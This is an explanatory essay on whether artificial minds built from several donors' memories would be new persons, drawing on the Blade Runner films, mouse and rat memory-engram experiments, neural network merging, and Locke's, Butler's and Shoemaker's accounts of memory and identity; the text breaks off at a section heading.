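# Artificial minds made from several people's memories, and whether they would be new persons

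## What is a patchwork mind, and is Rachael one?

A composite, or patchwork mind, is an artificial mind assembled from the memories or other mental contents of two or more people, who are called its donors whether or not they consented. Nobody has built one, and it may not be possible. Philosophers of personal identity still have reason to care about composites, because many theories give memory a large part in making someone the same person over time, and a composite would seem to remember the lives of several different people. It is unclear whether it would be one of those people or someone new.

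The usual example of a patchwork mind is Rachael, from Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), which is loosely based on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). She doesn't quite fit, because all her borrowed memories come from one woman.

### What the two films show

The story takes place in Los Angeles in 2019. The Tyrell Corporation makes replicants, artificial humans of flesh and blood who start life as adults and do slave labour in colonies off Earth. Rachael works for the head of the company, Eldon Tyrell, and believes that she is human. Rick Deckard, whose job is to hunt down and kill escaped replicants, gives her the Voight-Kampff test, which looks for involuntary signs of emotion. It usually takes twenty or thirty questions to expose a replicant, but it takes more than a hundred to expose Rachael.

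Rachael comes to Deckard's flat with a photograph of herself and her mother. He replies by reciting two of her childhood memories, one of them about a spider outside her window whose young hatched and ate it. She finishes the story for him. *BR Multi Script*, Netrunner's fan transcript comparing three versions of the film, gives his next words as "Those aren't your memories. They're somebody else's. They're Tyrell's niece's." Later Rachael plays his piano, which she hadn't known she could do. She tells him she remembers lessons, but not whether she or the niece took them.

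Rachael has only one donor, the niece. A full copy is a mind made to reproduce one person's whole psychology. Rachael has an unknown part of the niece's psychology in a new body, so she is a partial copy. Different cuts of the film don't change this. In *Philosophy and Blade Runner*, Shanahan (2014) counts seven versions and finds most of the differences between them technical, and the line about the niece appears in all three that Netrunner compared. In Dick's novel, even the single donor is doubtful. IAI's *Who Is Rachael?*, an article for general readers, points out that the book's Rachael at first thinks she is the manufacturer's niece, and that readers never learn whether he had one.

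Rachael seems to remember a spider that Tyrell's niece saw and never told anyone about. No video or diary could have been the source, so IAI infers that Tyrell must have taken the memory from his niece and put it into Rachael. That is the natural reading, though the film never shows the procedure. If it is right, Rachael has what philosophers call a quasi-memory, an apparent memory caused in the right way by someone's experience, whether or not that experience was one's own.

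Tyrell tells Deckard that the company gives replicants memories to make them easier to control. Replicants have only a few years in which to gather experience, and the company has noticed that this leaves them emotionally raw. A past provides "a cushion or pillow for their emotions". Tyrell calls Rachael an experiment, nothing more. Nobody meant the memories as a way for his niece to live on, and nobody told Rachael about them, which wronged her.

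The hero of the sequel, *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), is K, a replicant who works for the police. Unlike Rachael at the start of the first film, he knows that he is a replicant and that his childhood memories are implants. Ana Stelline, a designer who lives in a sterile chamber, makes such memories for the company that now manufactures replicants. She tells K that the company needs her talent "to maintain a stable product", so the implants still serve Tyrell's purpose after his death. She is supposed to invent the memories, because the law forbids using real ones.

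K has a memory of a child in an orphanage who is chased by a gang of boys and hides a carved wooden horse in a furnace. He finds the horse at the orphanage, and Stelline looks at the memory and confirms that someone lived it. K concludes that he was born rather than made, and that he is the lost child of Rachael and Deckard. In fact the child was a girl, Stelline herself, who had put this memory from her own past into her work. In *The best memories*, Heersmink and McCarroll describe K as a kind of mirror image of Rachael. She believes her memories are genuine and learns that they are implants, while he believes his is an implant and comes to suspect that it is genuine.

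K isn't a clear composite either. The film identifies only one person whose real experience he carries. His other childhood memories appear to be invented, so someone created them but nobody lived through the events they depict.

### Remembering the lessons and being able to play

The piano scene shows a difference between kinds of memory that matters to anyone who wants to build a mind out of parts. Episodic memory is memory of an event as something one lived through, such as the spider, the lesson or the teacher's cold hands. Knowing that spiders lay eggs is factual memory, and being able to play a nocturne is a skill. Ordinary people often have one kind without another. A man knows where he was born without remembering the day, and a pianist can play a piece long after she has forgotten learning it.

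Fortin (2024), in *Blade Runner's Replicant Humanity*, thinks that Rachael's piano playing should have shown her that her memories were false. If she learned to play by practising, she did so in the few years since the company made her, and her memories of that practice would have exposed the childhood lessons as false. If the company built the skill into her, she never needed lessons, and the remembered ones would have meant nothing to her. The second half of this argument is weak, because a woman who remembers lessons and finds that she can play has the same evidence as any other pianist. She cannot tell from her playing that she was given the skill and the memories of the lessons on the same day. Rachael starts to doubt the lessons only after Deckard tells her about the niece.

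Fortin also argues that to make Rachael believe in her childhood, Tyrell would have had to implant all of the niece's childhood memories, not just a few, because a person has to be able to connect the child she remembers with the adult she is. Even the full set might come without the sense of self that accompanied it in the niece. Fortin may be asking too much, since most adults remember only scattered scenes from their early years and don't doubt that they were children. But he is surely right that a memory isn't enough by itself. A picture of a piano lesson becomes Rachael's memory only if something in her takes the pupil to be herself, and whoever builds a composite has to supply that too.

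### Ann, Ben and Cleo

Rachael would be a composite if Tyrell had taken her memory of the spider from his niece and her memory of the piano lessons from his secretary. From here, it is easier to use invented donors than characters from the film.

Ann is a nurse. She remembers sitting at her sister's deathbed and promising to look after her sister's son. Ben is a carpenter who, at twelve, set fire to a neighbour's barn and let his brother take the blame. Cleo is a pianist. The memories she would least like to lose are of her lessons with an old teacher and the evening she met her husband. An engineer could do at least three different things with their memories.

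The engineer could pick out separate memories and place them in a new mind. The composite then remembers the deathbed, the burning barn and the lessons as things it lived through, though each memory can be traced to one donor. The rest of the mind, including its language, its temperament and whatever does the remembering, comes from elsewhere. The altered Rachael is a mind of this kind, which is a patchwork in the plainest sense. The memories may not fit together. The composite remembers being twelve in Ben's village with a box of matches, and also being twelve in the city at Cleo's teacher's piano. Unless the engineer edits one of the scenes, the composite is left with an inconsistent past. It may also remember the lessons but be unable to play a note, because Cleo's skill has to be transferred separately.

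Another engineer might record Ann, Ben, Cleo and many other people, and build a general model of a human mind by averaging over their brains. Averaging preserves the traits people share and weakens the rest. In the simplest case, with a thousand equally weighted donors, a trait that only Ben has enters the average at a thousandth of its strength, while a trait that everyone has keeps its full strength. Such a mind might speak, recognise faces and know that fire burns, but it probably wouldn't remember the barn. All three donors helped to make it, yet nobody could identify any part of it as Ben's.

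The engineer could instead merge the three whole minds, combining all of Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's memories, intentions, habits and loves without selecting among them or averaging them out. Philosophers call the joining of two people into one "fusion", and this is fusion with three. Afterwards Ann, Ben and Cleo may no longer exist separately. In the other two cases, they could go on with their separate lives if the engineer were able to record their brains without harming them.

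People who disagree about composites may be thinking of different kinds. Someone who says a composite obviously isn't Ann is probably thinking of the average, or of a patchwork with two or three of her memories. The claim is much less obvious for a merger that contains her whole mind.

### The same person, or someone just like her

"Is it Ann?" can also be a question about numerical identity, which is being the same thing, or about exact likeness, which is having all the same features. If an engineer made a perfect copy of Ann while she was at work on the ward, the copy would be exactly like her when it woke, but there would be two women. IAI makes the point with Rachael. Suppose Tyrell had given her all the niece's memories up to the age of twenty. If the niece were alive and well in Ohio, Rachael could not also be her, though one might be tempted to say she was the niece in other cases,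 especially if the niece was dying and Tyrell did it to save her.

How Rachael came to resemble the niece may also matter. In a discussion that covers the Blade Runner films, the Oxford Uehiro Centre distinguishes being psychologically exactly like someone from being continuous with that person through the normal cause. The normal cause is that enough of the same brain continues to exist. Whatever Rachael has of the niece came to her in some other way.

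Asking who somebody is can also mean asking about their history and character. Heersmink and McCarroll observe that K arguably never doubts that he is the same individual from one day to the next. He wants to know whose son he is, what his history is, and what reasons he has for acting as he does. They draw on the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who separates the question of whether someone is the same person at another time from the question of which characteristics and which story are truly that person's. A composite could have a clear answer to one question and not to the other. It might be plain that the thing on the bench today is the same thing that was there yesterday, but unclear whether the burning barn belongs in its story.

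### Subjects, persons and those who can be wronged

A subject of experience is whatever has a given set of experiences. For example, the subject of a pain is whatever feels it. On most accounts, a person is a subject that also has self-awareness, reasons for what it does, and a view of its own past and future, though philosophers dispute whether this is enough. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A mouse in pain is a subject, and most people think it has some moral status, but few would call it a person.

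Heersmink and McCarroll distinguish being human from being a person. They treat being human as a biological fact about bodies and descent, and personhood as a moral category that depends on capacities such as agency, consciousness and self-awareness, which come in degrees. In their view, replicants are not biologically human, but the sequel suggests that they are persons. They also allow that a human being who isn't a person may still have rights, though no obligations, so even on their account moral status extends beyond personhood.

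Heersmink and McCarroll discuss Mr Thompson, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose memory lasted a few seconds and who made up a new story about himself for everyone who spoke to him. They say that he has a minimal self, the bare capacity for experience, but lacks a narrative self, a connected story that runs from his past into his future. They still count him as a person. If they are right, having memories that don't form a connected story would not by itself stop a composite mind from being a person.

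The films offer a case to think about, but not an argument that settles any of this. Their test measures empathy, while K guesses that being born is what counts. Dick and Scott didn't even agree about what replicants are. Shanahan reports that Dick thought them deplorable, heartless and less than human, while Scott saw them as supermen who couldn't fly.

### Why compare it with a copy

Copying one person is the natural comparison because philosophers have worked on it for decades, and because it differs from making a composite in the number of donors, which anyone can vary deliberately. A fair comparison must also account for how many of Ann's memories are kept. A perfect copy of Ann has a better claim to be Ann than a composite with a third of her memories, but most of that difference may come from the missing two thirds rather than from adding Ben's and Cleo's memories.

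A better control is a partial copy, which is what Rachael is. A partial copy of Ann might have a third of her memories and nothing from anyone else, with the gaps left empty or filled with scenes invented by someone like Stelline. A composite might have the same third, with the gaps filled by Ben's and Cleo's memories. Both minds have the same amount of Ann in them, so if the partial copy isn't Ann, it's hard to see how adding another donor's memory of a burning barn could make the composite Ann. Anything special about the composite has to come from the other donors' memories, which are of pasts that real people lived and may still remember, where the partial copy has only blanks or fiction.

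## Could the memories of several people be put into one working mind?

No existing technique can combine several people's memories in one working mind. Nobody has moved the memory of a lived event from a human brain into another mind, and a composite would need many such memories, from at least two people, in a mind that could use them all. In the closest experiments, scientists have given mice false fears and used one rat's brain activity to help another rat through a memory task. But those memories were very simple, and the experiments either worked within a single animal or relied on the animals being alike in ways that human life stories are not.

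### What an engineer would have to copy

Neuroscientists call the physical record of a memory an engram. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) defines it as the lasting physical or chemical changes that learning makes in the brain. A cell counts as an engram cell if the original experience activates and changes it, and if encountering part of that experience again reactivates it and brings the memory back. On this account, an engram isn't yet a memory, but it makes remembering possible when something reactivates it.

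Ann's memory of her promise to her sister is probably spread across many parts of her brain, so an engineer probably couldn't copy it by copying one small clump of cells. When a mouse learns to fear a box in which it got a shock, cells in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure essential for remembering events, may represent the box. Cells in the amygdala may represent the fear, and cells in the cortex may represent the sights and smells. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a preliminary study that searched 409 regions of the mouse brain for the parts of one such memory, and found that many of the likely parts were connected to each other and active together. The memory of a deathbed promise is probably spread at least as widely in a human brain.

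Some of the same cells are also used in other memories. Technology Networks' *A Neural "Switchboard" Keeps Memories Organized* describes a 2026 study in mice, led by researchers at NYU Langone Health, in which about one in four memory cells in the hippocampus acted as a shared hub linking incoming and outgoing signals. An engineer who copied every cell that fires when Ann remembers the deathbed would therefore also copy parts of her other memories. Leaving out the shared cells would probably damage the memory of the deathbed.

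Researchers haven't even settled which features of the cells matter. For decades the usual answer was the strength of the synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells communicate. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a notice from a Japanese sleep research institute, reports a result that challenges this. Researchers put mice into artificial hibernation and imaged their brains before, during and after it. More than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared and the firing of its neurons fell by roughly 70%, yet the mice remembered as well as before, and in some cases better. The surviving synapses tended to belong to tight clusters of engram synapses, or to terminals that each touch several receiving spines. The team concludes that keeping a long-term memory depends on how its synapses are arranged, not on how strong each one is.

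If that holds up, an engineer could ignore much of the wiring but would have to get the rest right, down to details that the team needed an electron microscope to see.

A copied engram might also be present in the composite but never be recalled. In one experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa review, mice learned to fear a box and immediately received a drug that blocks protein synthesis. Back in the box a day later, they hardly froze. But when the researchers used light to switch on the cells that had been active during the training, the mice froze, even eight days after training. The memory had survived, but the box did not trigger it. A composite could likewise hold Ann's memory of the deathbed but fail to recall it on seeing a photograph of her sister, because nobody had connected the memory to whatever in the composite recognises faces.

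### False memories that never left the mouse

The best-known work on artificial memory is an experiment by Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), reported in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*. They used mice genetically altered so that active neurons make a light-sensitive protein. The protein labels those neurons, and researchers can later switch them on with light from an optical fibre. A drug in the mice's food stops the labelling, so the researchers can choose which experience to label.

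A mouse first explored a harmless box, A, while the active cells in its dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, acquired the light-sensitive protein. The next day the researchers put it in a different box, B, and gave it foot shocks while using light to reactivate the cells that had been active in box A. When the mouse returned to box A it froze in fear, though it had never been shocked there. It didn't freeze in an unfamiliar box, C. The experiment used eight mice with the protein, and six controls with only a fluorescent marker didn't show this fear. In a further version with 11 experimental mice, the effect was again absent in 12 mice with only the marker, and in nine that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. The same method also made other mice avoid one of two chambers.

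The procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The sets of cells activated by two different boxes overlapped by about 1% in the dentate gyrus and about 30% in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may rely more on when cells fire and less on which ones do. If so, knowing which cells to activate would be enough to bring back a memory in the dentate gyrus but not in CA1.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about composite minds, though, is that no memory passed between animals. Each mouse had formed its own memory of box A by walking around in it, and the researchers only attached fear to that memory, without having to work out how the cells represented the box. This method could not have given the same memory to a second mouse that had never seen box A, because that mouse would have had no cells that stood for the box.

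The experiment suggests that in mice, a remembered scene can be edited separately from the feeling that goes with it, because a researcher can attach fear to a neutral place. An engineer might one day be able to transfer Ben's memory of the burning barn without his guilt, though it is debatable whether that would still be the same memory.

It also shows, on a small scale, what can happen when someone activates two memories at once. The artificial fear of box A weakened the real fear of box B, and Josselyn and Tonegawa put each at roughly half the strength of an ordinary fear memory. They contrast this with an experiment by Mayford and colleagues, who labelled active cells across the brain and reactivated them for longer, using a drug instead of light. Those mice didn't freeze in box A, and they froze in box B only when the researchers also reactivated the cells from box A, so they had apparently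 formed one hybrid memory that needed both. Careless work on a composite might likewise merge Ben's memory of the barn with Cleo's memory of the piano into a scene that neither of them would recognise.

### A memory of something that happened to nobody

Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, went further and built a memory without any real event. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* explains the design. Acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom, activates a particular type of receptor in the mouse's nose. The researchers bred mice in which light could switch on the nerve cells with that receptor. First they paired the light with a real foot shock, and the mice later avoided the smell of cherry blossom. Then they replaced the shock with stimulation of a nerve pathway that normally signals something unpleasant.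 These mice also avoided the smell, though they had never smelled it before or received a shock. Josselyn and Tonegawa report that when the researchers instead stimulated a pathway that signals reward, the mice were attracted to the smell.

This result is impressive, partly because the researchers tested the memory with an actual odour and not just with more light. But the method depended on genes determining which olfactory cells respond to acetophenone, which let the researchers find the corresponding cells in every mouse, including mice that had never smelled it. No gene determines which cells Cleo uses to remember her piano teacher. Her own history determined that, and Ann's brain has no matching set of cells to stimulate.

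The memory was also only a link between a smell and something bad, and the mice may have had no scene in mind. Scientific American doesn't expect anyone to use the method on people soon, because it requires genetic engineering, injections of virus into the brain and implanted optical fibres.

### The donor rats

Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, come closest to moving a memory from one individual to another. They used six donor rats and five recipients. In the task, a lever appears and the rat presses it. After a delay, two levers appear, and the rat gets water only if it presses the one it didn't press before, so it has to remember which one that was. The donors had practiced extensively with long delays. The recipients knew the sequence of actions, but had never had to wait longer than the one to three seconds it took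 them to cross to the opposite wall and poke a sensor.

Each rat had 32 fine wires in its hippocampus, half in an area called CA3 and half in CA1, which receives signals from CA3. A mathematical model predicted the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3, and identified the patterns that were associated with correct choices later. The donor and the recipient then worked at the same time in separate chambers, with the first lever in the same position for both. Whenever the donor produced a strong pattern, a computer converted it into electrical pulses and sent them to the corresponding places in the recipient's CA1 while the recipient was pressing its own lever. The recipient then faced an unfamiliar delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

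The recipients chose correctly significantly more often on trials with the pulses than on trials without them, though less often than fully trained rats. Scrambling the model removed the benefit, and so did sending the pulses three seconds late. Pulses based on the recipient's own patterns didn't help either.

Deadwyler and colleagues call this the transfer of a memory, and the timing supports this. The pulses came up to 16 seconds before the choice, so they can't simply have pushed the rat towards a lever. But the recipient had just pressed the same lever as the donor, so it needed the donor only to help it remember its own press. The most natural reading is that the donor supplied a better way of recording the press, one that an experienced rat's brain produces and a beginner's doesn't. A more convincing test of transfer would have the donor press the left lever while the recipient pressed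 nothing, and then see whether the recipient avoided the left one.

One recipient received pulses from two donors, whose patterns were very similar and helped it almost equally. A doctor would want that from a medical device, but it wouldn't help someone hoping to build a mind out of Ann and Ben, because nothing specific to either donor was transferred.

Memories might also be transferred through molecules or tissue. Scientific American mentions work on sea slugs in which RNA from one animal carried a memory to another, and Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, writes that transplanted brain tissue can do the same. He adds that moths keep some memories from their time as caterpillars, although most of the caterpillar's brain breaks down in between. If he is right, a memory can sometimes survive without the exact arrangement of cells that first held it. But the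 slug acquires only a changed readiness to react, and nobody has shown that a molecule could carry a memory like Cleo's of the evening she met her husband.

The nearest thing to this in people is the hippocampal prosthesis, a set of implanted electrodes that stimulates the hippocampus to improve memory. According to the review *Delaying memory decline*, two research groups were testing this kind of stimulation in humans by 2020, and the first results were positive. The review expresses hope that such implants could help people with head injuries turn short-term memories into lasting ones, but these would be the patients' own memories rather than someone else's. In a 2026 study described in EPFL's *Rejuvenating neurons restores learning and memory in mice*, a short pulse of three genes in engram neurons restored the memory of mice after it had declined, but each mouse again recovered only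 what its own brain had lost.

### Why two minds can't simply be averaged

Suppose someone solves all of these problems and can read everything out of Ann's and Ben's brains. They would still have to combine the two sets of data, and the most obvious method can fail even with two tiny artificial networks whose outputs match for every input.

Each network takes in a number, *x*, and has two units in the middle. Each unit multiplies *x* by its input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Engineers call such a unit rectified. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products.

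Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). If *x* is 3, its first unit gives 3 and its second gives 0, and the output is 3 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3. If *x* is −3, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 3, and the output is −3. In general

A(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*.

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its input and output weights are both (−1, 1). It also returns *x*. We now average the two networks weight by weight.

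| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for *x* = 3 | Output for *x* = −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 | −3 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Every weight has cancelled, so the averaged network returns 0 for any input. A and B both work, and they do the same job in the same way. Averaging fails because it pairs units by position, and the units in the same position do opposite things.

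Swapping B's units before averaging solves the problem here, because B then has exactly the same weights as A, and so does their average. Two units have only two possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800, and real networks have far more units. Engineers who merge separately trained networks therefore use algorithms that pair units with similar weights or responses before averaging.

How well merging works depends heavily on where the networks came from. It is easiest when they began as copies of one trained network and engineers then trained each copy a little further on different material. The copies' units still mostly correspond, so plain averaging often gives a good result. Networks that started from different random weights are harder to merge. Matching their units helps, sometimes a lot, but the merged network can still do worse than the originals.

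Ann and Ben are more like the networks with different starting points. They grew up with different brains in different places, and did not diverge from a shared adult brain. Two copies of Ann who had lived apart for a year would be much better candidates for averaging. So on engineering grounds alone, merging copies of one person is more promising than making a composite of several.

Matching units also doesn't resolve disagreements between networks. A third network, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (3, −3), returns 3*x*. Its units already line up with A's, but averaging the two gives a network with output weights of (2, −2), which returns 2*x*, unlike either original. If Ben remembers being twelve in a village and Cleo remembers being twelve in a city, the averaged mind might vaguely remember a childhood in a medium-sized town, or have no clear childhood memories at all, rather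 than remember both childhoods.

An engineer can avoid the cancellation by putting A's two units and B's two units side by side in one network of four and halving all the output weights. The combined network then returns *x* without any matching. This is closer to a merger than to an average, since everything from both networks is still there. But A's units and B's units interact only when the network adds up their results. Two whole minds joined this way would still be two minds, with a shared output. To get a single mind that could compare Ben's village with Cleo's city, someone would have to build useful connections between them.

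### Joining brains instead of blending them

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose building such connections. They imagine two or more minds linked so closely that whatever one can consciously recall, the others eventually can too. They describe three ways to link minds like this, and acknowledge leaving out most of the details.

The most direct way is to connect two living brains as the two halves of one brain are already connected. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the halves, contains 200–250 million axons, the long fibres along which neurons send signals. Sotala and Valpola think joining two minds would take a number of connections of a similar order of magnitude, probably at least millions. For comparison, they cite a 96-electrode array that let a person control a robotic hand by thought.

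They call the remaining problem "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques", which was optimistic. Neuralink's implant, first placed in a person in 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, roughly ten times as many as the array they cited. With 200 million axons, that still leaves nearly 200,000 for each electrode. An electrode is also less selective than an axon, because it picks up or stimulates whatever cells are near it, while an axon makes contact with particular cells.

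Sotala and Valpola expect the direct link to produce one stream of conscious thought with access to both brains' knowledge. They base this on the reverse case, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum and one stream seems to become two. If someone later removed the link, each person would lose access to what was stored in the other's brain, except for what had passed across while they were joined. This is one reason they prefer a different route.

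That route uses an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain's outer layer. A person would first have the device connected to her brain. Over months or years, the brain and device would learn to interpret each other's signals, just as areas of the cortex have to learn to interpret signals from their neighbours. The device would gradually take on some of the brain's work, including storing memories. She would connect it to somebody else's device only after that, and the two people could then begin to share what they knew. If her brain eventually failed, the device might by then be able to keep working without it.

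The plan assumes that most of the cortex works by variations on one general method, so an engineer wouldn't have to design hundreds of different artificial parts. Sotala and Valpola support this with experiments on young animals. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. Sotala and Valpola also assume that the device could join in the competition by which parts of the cortex settle on one thing to attend to. Even if both assumptions are right, they only make it likely that a brain could learn to use the device. They offer little evidence about whether one person's memories would make sense to another.

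The proposal's best idea here is a standard interface. Sotala and Valpola compare it to a language, which takes years to learn but then lets strangers talk immediately. Ann's brain would learn to translate its own signals into the standard code, and Ben's would do the same, so nobody would have to find a cell in Ben's brain that corresponds to one in Ann's. In terms of the small networks, each person would do the matching in advance. Nobody knows whether a brain could translate a whole episode into such a code, including the smell of the ward and the sister's hand.

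In their remaining scenario, engineers first make a complete emulation of each brain, a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Adding a connection between a neuron of Albert's and a neuron of Bob's might then be no different in kind from adding one between two neurons of Albert's. Sotala and Valpola regard this as mainly a problem for computer science. They are right that a programmer could add the connection with a line of code, but she would still have to work out for herself which neurons to connect. She could keep the originals and experiment on copies until something worked, but some of the failed attempts might produce minds in distress.

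Sotala and Valpola suspected that the exocortex would come before emulation, because researchers were already working on brain prostheses. Most of the emulation methods they considered viable also involve cutting the original brain into thin slices and scanning them, which many people may not like. They admitted that nobody knew what kind of merging would leave a mind sane and functional. To build a mind from selected memories, they suggested copying part of a digital brain or exocortex, which might carry over memories and skills without all the donor's desires. Research on engrams suggests this would be harder than it sounds, because a single memory is spread over many brain regions and shares cells with other memories.

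Brain mapping has already produced something a little like a composite. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists pieced together its classic wiring diagram, published in 1986, from electron microscope images of several worms. Nearly every neuron has a recognisable counterpart in every other worm, so a piece of one animal could fill a gap in another. The 2024 wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, by contrast, is based on a single female. Neither diagram is an emulation, because a map of connections leaves out much of what determines how the cells behave. The worm diagram is also an encouraging precedent only for species whose brains share a cell-by-cell plan. Human brains share a plan at the level of regions, but a given neuron in Ann has no counterpart in Ben.

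### Is a language model already a composite?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually from the writing of an enormous number of people. It resembles a composite in that many people contributed to one working system, and most of what they contributed is mixed together in the same weights. It can write in the first person about a sister's death and sometimes reproduce a passage from one particular author. Of the three cases with Ann, Ben and Cleo, it is most like the average, because what many people wrote usually leaves a stronger trace than what only one person wrote.

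Engineers make a language model by training a single network on many people's text, rather than by averaging minds. They have no separate networks whose units must be matched, which is why language models are possible and composites so far aren't. But the network learns only from what people wrote down. Ben never told anyone that he set fire to the barn, so a model trained on every word he wrote might reproduce his spelling mistakes and his opinions about timber but would contain nothing about the fire. Cleo may have described her piano lessons in a letter, but the model would be trained on her description of the memory rather than on the engram itself.

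## Can anyone remember what another person did?

Suppose an engineer copies the engram itself, and a composite wakes with an apparent memory of Cleo's piano lessons. In the ordinary sense of the word, the composite can't remember those lessons, because it never took them and people remember only what they themselves lived through. This limit on what counts as remembering has caused serious trouble for the theory that memory makes someone the same person over time. The best-known solution is a concept that also suits composites very well.

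### Locke's theory and Butler's objection

The theory comes from a chapter that John Locke added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. It is the same person as far back as its consciousness reaches, which most readers take to mean as far back as it remembers. The philosopher Helen Beebee, who wrote IAI's article on Rachael, gives a simple version in which someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the one today can remember some of the earlier one's experiences. On this view, if Dr Jekyll can't remember Mr Hyde's crimes, they are two people, and Jekyll isn't guilty of the crimes, though he may be guilty of knowingly drinking the serum.

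This is too strict, because people forget. The usual repair, as *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* explains, is to require only a chain of overlapping memories. A woman of eighty who has forgotten being seven is still the same person she was at seven if she remembers being forty and, at forty, remembered being seven.

Bishop Joseph Butler's objection, from 1736, is harder to answer. He thought it self-evident that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". If Ann really remembers, rather than imagines, sitting at her sister's deathbed, then she was there. Calling her memory real already assumes that she is the woman who sat there, so the memory can't explain what makes her that woman. Beebee's example is that only Harrison Ford can really remember starring as Deckard. To find out whether a man's memory of it is genuine, one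 would first have to find out whether he is Harrison Ford.

If Butler is right, a composite's memories can't help us decide who it is, because its memory of the deathbed is genuine only if it is Ann, and that is what is in dispute.

### Shoemaker's quasi-memory

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, tries to break the circle by replacing memory with quasi-memory. Rachael quasi-remembers the niece's spider. On his account, a composite quasi-remembers Ben's burning barn if it meets the following conditions.

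1. The composite has knowledge of the fire that it didn't work out from diaries, photographs or other evidence.
2. Its present state of mind matches an earlier state of mind that consisted in seeing the fire, or in being directly aware of it in some other way.
3. That earlier state belonged to someone or other, who need not have been the composite.
4. The earlier state caused the present one in the right way.

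Ordinary memory is the special case in which the "someone or other" is the person now remembering. Shoemaker also distinguishes between quasi-remembering an action from the inside, as the person who did it, and from the outside, as an onlooker. The composite seems to feel the match in its own fingers when it has Ben's memory, but it might seem to watch a boy running away if it had a neighbour's.

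Shoemaker doesn't define "the right way", but he gives an example of a wrong way. A man tells a friend about something he saw, then forgets it completely, and the friend later tells him about it. His own experience is a cause of what he now knows, yet he doesn't remember the event. Beebee imagines a man so obsessed with Donald Trump's speech to the Boy Scouts that he develops a vivid apparent memory of giving it. Even if it exactly matched Trump's own memory, it wouldn't be a quasi-memory, because the man built it from news footage and imagination. A reply to Beebee on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities suggests that the theory may be weakest here. The rule about causes must be strict enough to exclude absurd cases, but making it too strict may bring back the circularity.

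Shoemaker first tries leaving out the causal condition. Someone could then quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the bottom even if no stone ever did. It would be enough that one person saw a stone roll down the top half of a hill and another saw a different stone roll down the bottom half of a different hill. A mind with such quasi-memories couldn't begin to piece together a history of the world, since it could never tell whether two of its scenes involved the same stone or the same person. With the causal condition, somebody could in principle trace each part back to its source. An engineer who assembles a childhood from several donors' memories would need records good enough to trace them this way.

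Even with the right kind of cause, quasi-memory lacks a feature of ordinary memory that Shoemaker calls immunity to error through misidentification. If a man accurately remembers shouting that President Johnson should be impeached, he may wonder whether the man beside him was really John or John's double, but he can't sensibly wonder whether he himself was the one shouting. The composite, however, could be right about the match, the straw and the smell of smoke, and still be wrong that it lit the fire.

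Shoemaker answers Butler that one can describe the causal chain between two states of mind without first saying whose they are. He thinks that in a world where such chains never split or join, the states they connect always belong to one person, and quasi-remembering is simply remembering. He also wonders whether even the ordinary word "remember" requires identity. If surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and both patients woke up recalling his life, Shoemaker would find it natural to say that both remember it from the inside, though they can't both be him. If so, a composite could remember the barn in the ordinary sense.

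But in a composite the chains do join, and Shoemaker has an example of that too. In it, the body stores memories in the blood, so a patient who has a transfusion sometimes quasi-remembers a few of the donor's actions from the inside. Nobody would say that the patient had become someone else. Shoemaker compares the transfusion to a small tributary flowing into a river. He adds that a person's own memories must outnumber those from any one donor, or the donor's memories would be the main stream. So even in that world, someone who quasi-remembers doing something can reasonably presume, until he learns otherwise, that he did it.

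A new composite with equal shares of Ann, Ben and Cleo couldn't presume that it had done whatever it seemed to remember doing. On its first morning, it would have three sets of memories of equal size and no main set for them to join. The presumption would be wrong every time unless the composite was one of its donors, or all of them, and that would depend partly on how much of each it had.

### How Jane knows it was Paul

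Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, illustrated the idea with a story about Venice. Jane agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. When she wakes, she seems to remember walking across a marble square among pigeons and seeing a white church across the water against a dark cloud. She recognises the place from pictures. But she knows that she has never been to Italy and that Paul often goes to Venice, so she concludes that she is quasi-remembering something Paul saw. The scene still comes to her from the point of view of someone standing in the square, but she doesn't believe she was that person.

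Rachael has the niece's memory of the spider in the way that Jane has Paul's memory of the church, but she thinks the memory is her own until Deckard tells her otherwise. Beebee uses her case to show that one can't simply replace "remember" with "quasi-remember" in Locke's theory. That would make Rachael the niece because of a single quasi-memory, which is surely wrong. The theory would have to require many quasi-memories, and Beebee admits that any particular number looks arbitrary.

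The two women also differ in what they can check a memory against. Jane has decades of her own life, which included no trip to Italy. Rachael has at most a few years of her own, and all her earlier memories came from the same source as the one of the spider. A composite is in Rachael's position. It might notice that it seems to remember being twelve in two places at once, and infer that at least one of those memories belongs to somebody else. It would then naturally ask which one was its own, though it may be that neither was.

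### Can anyone take the "I" out of a memory?

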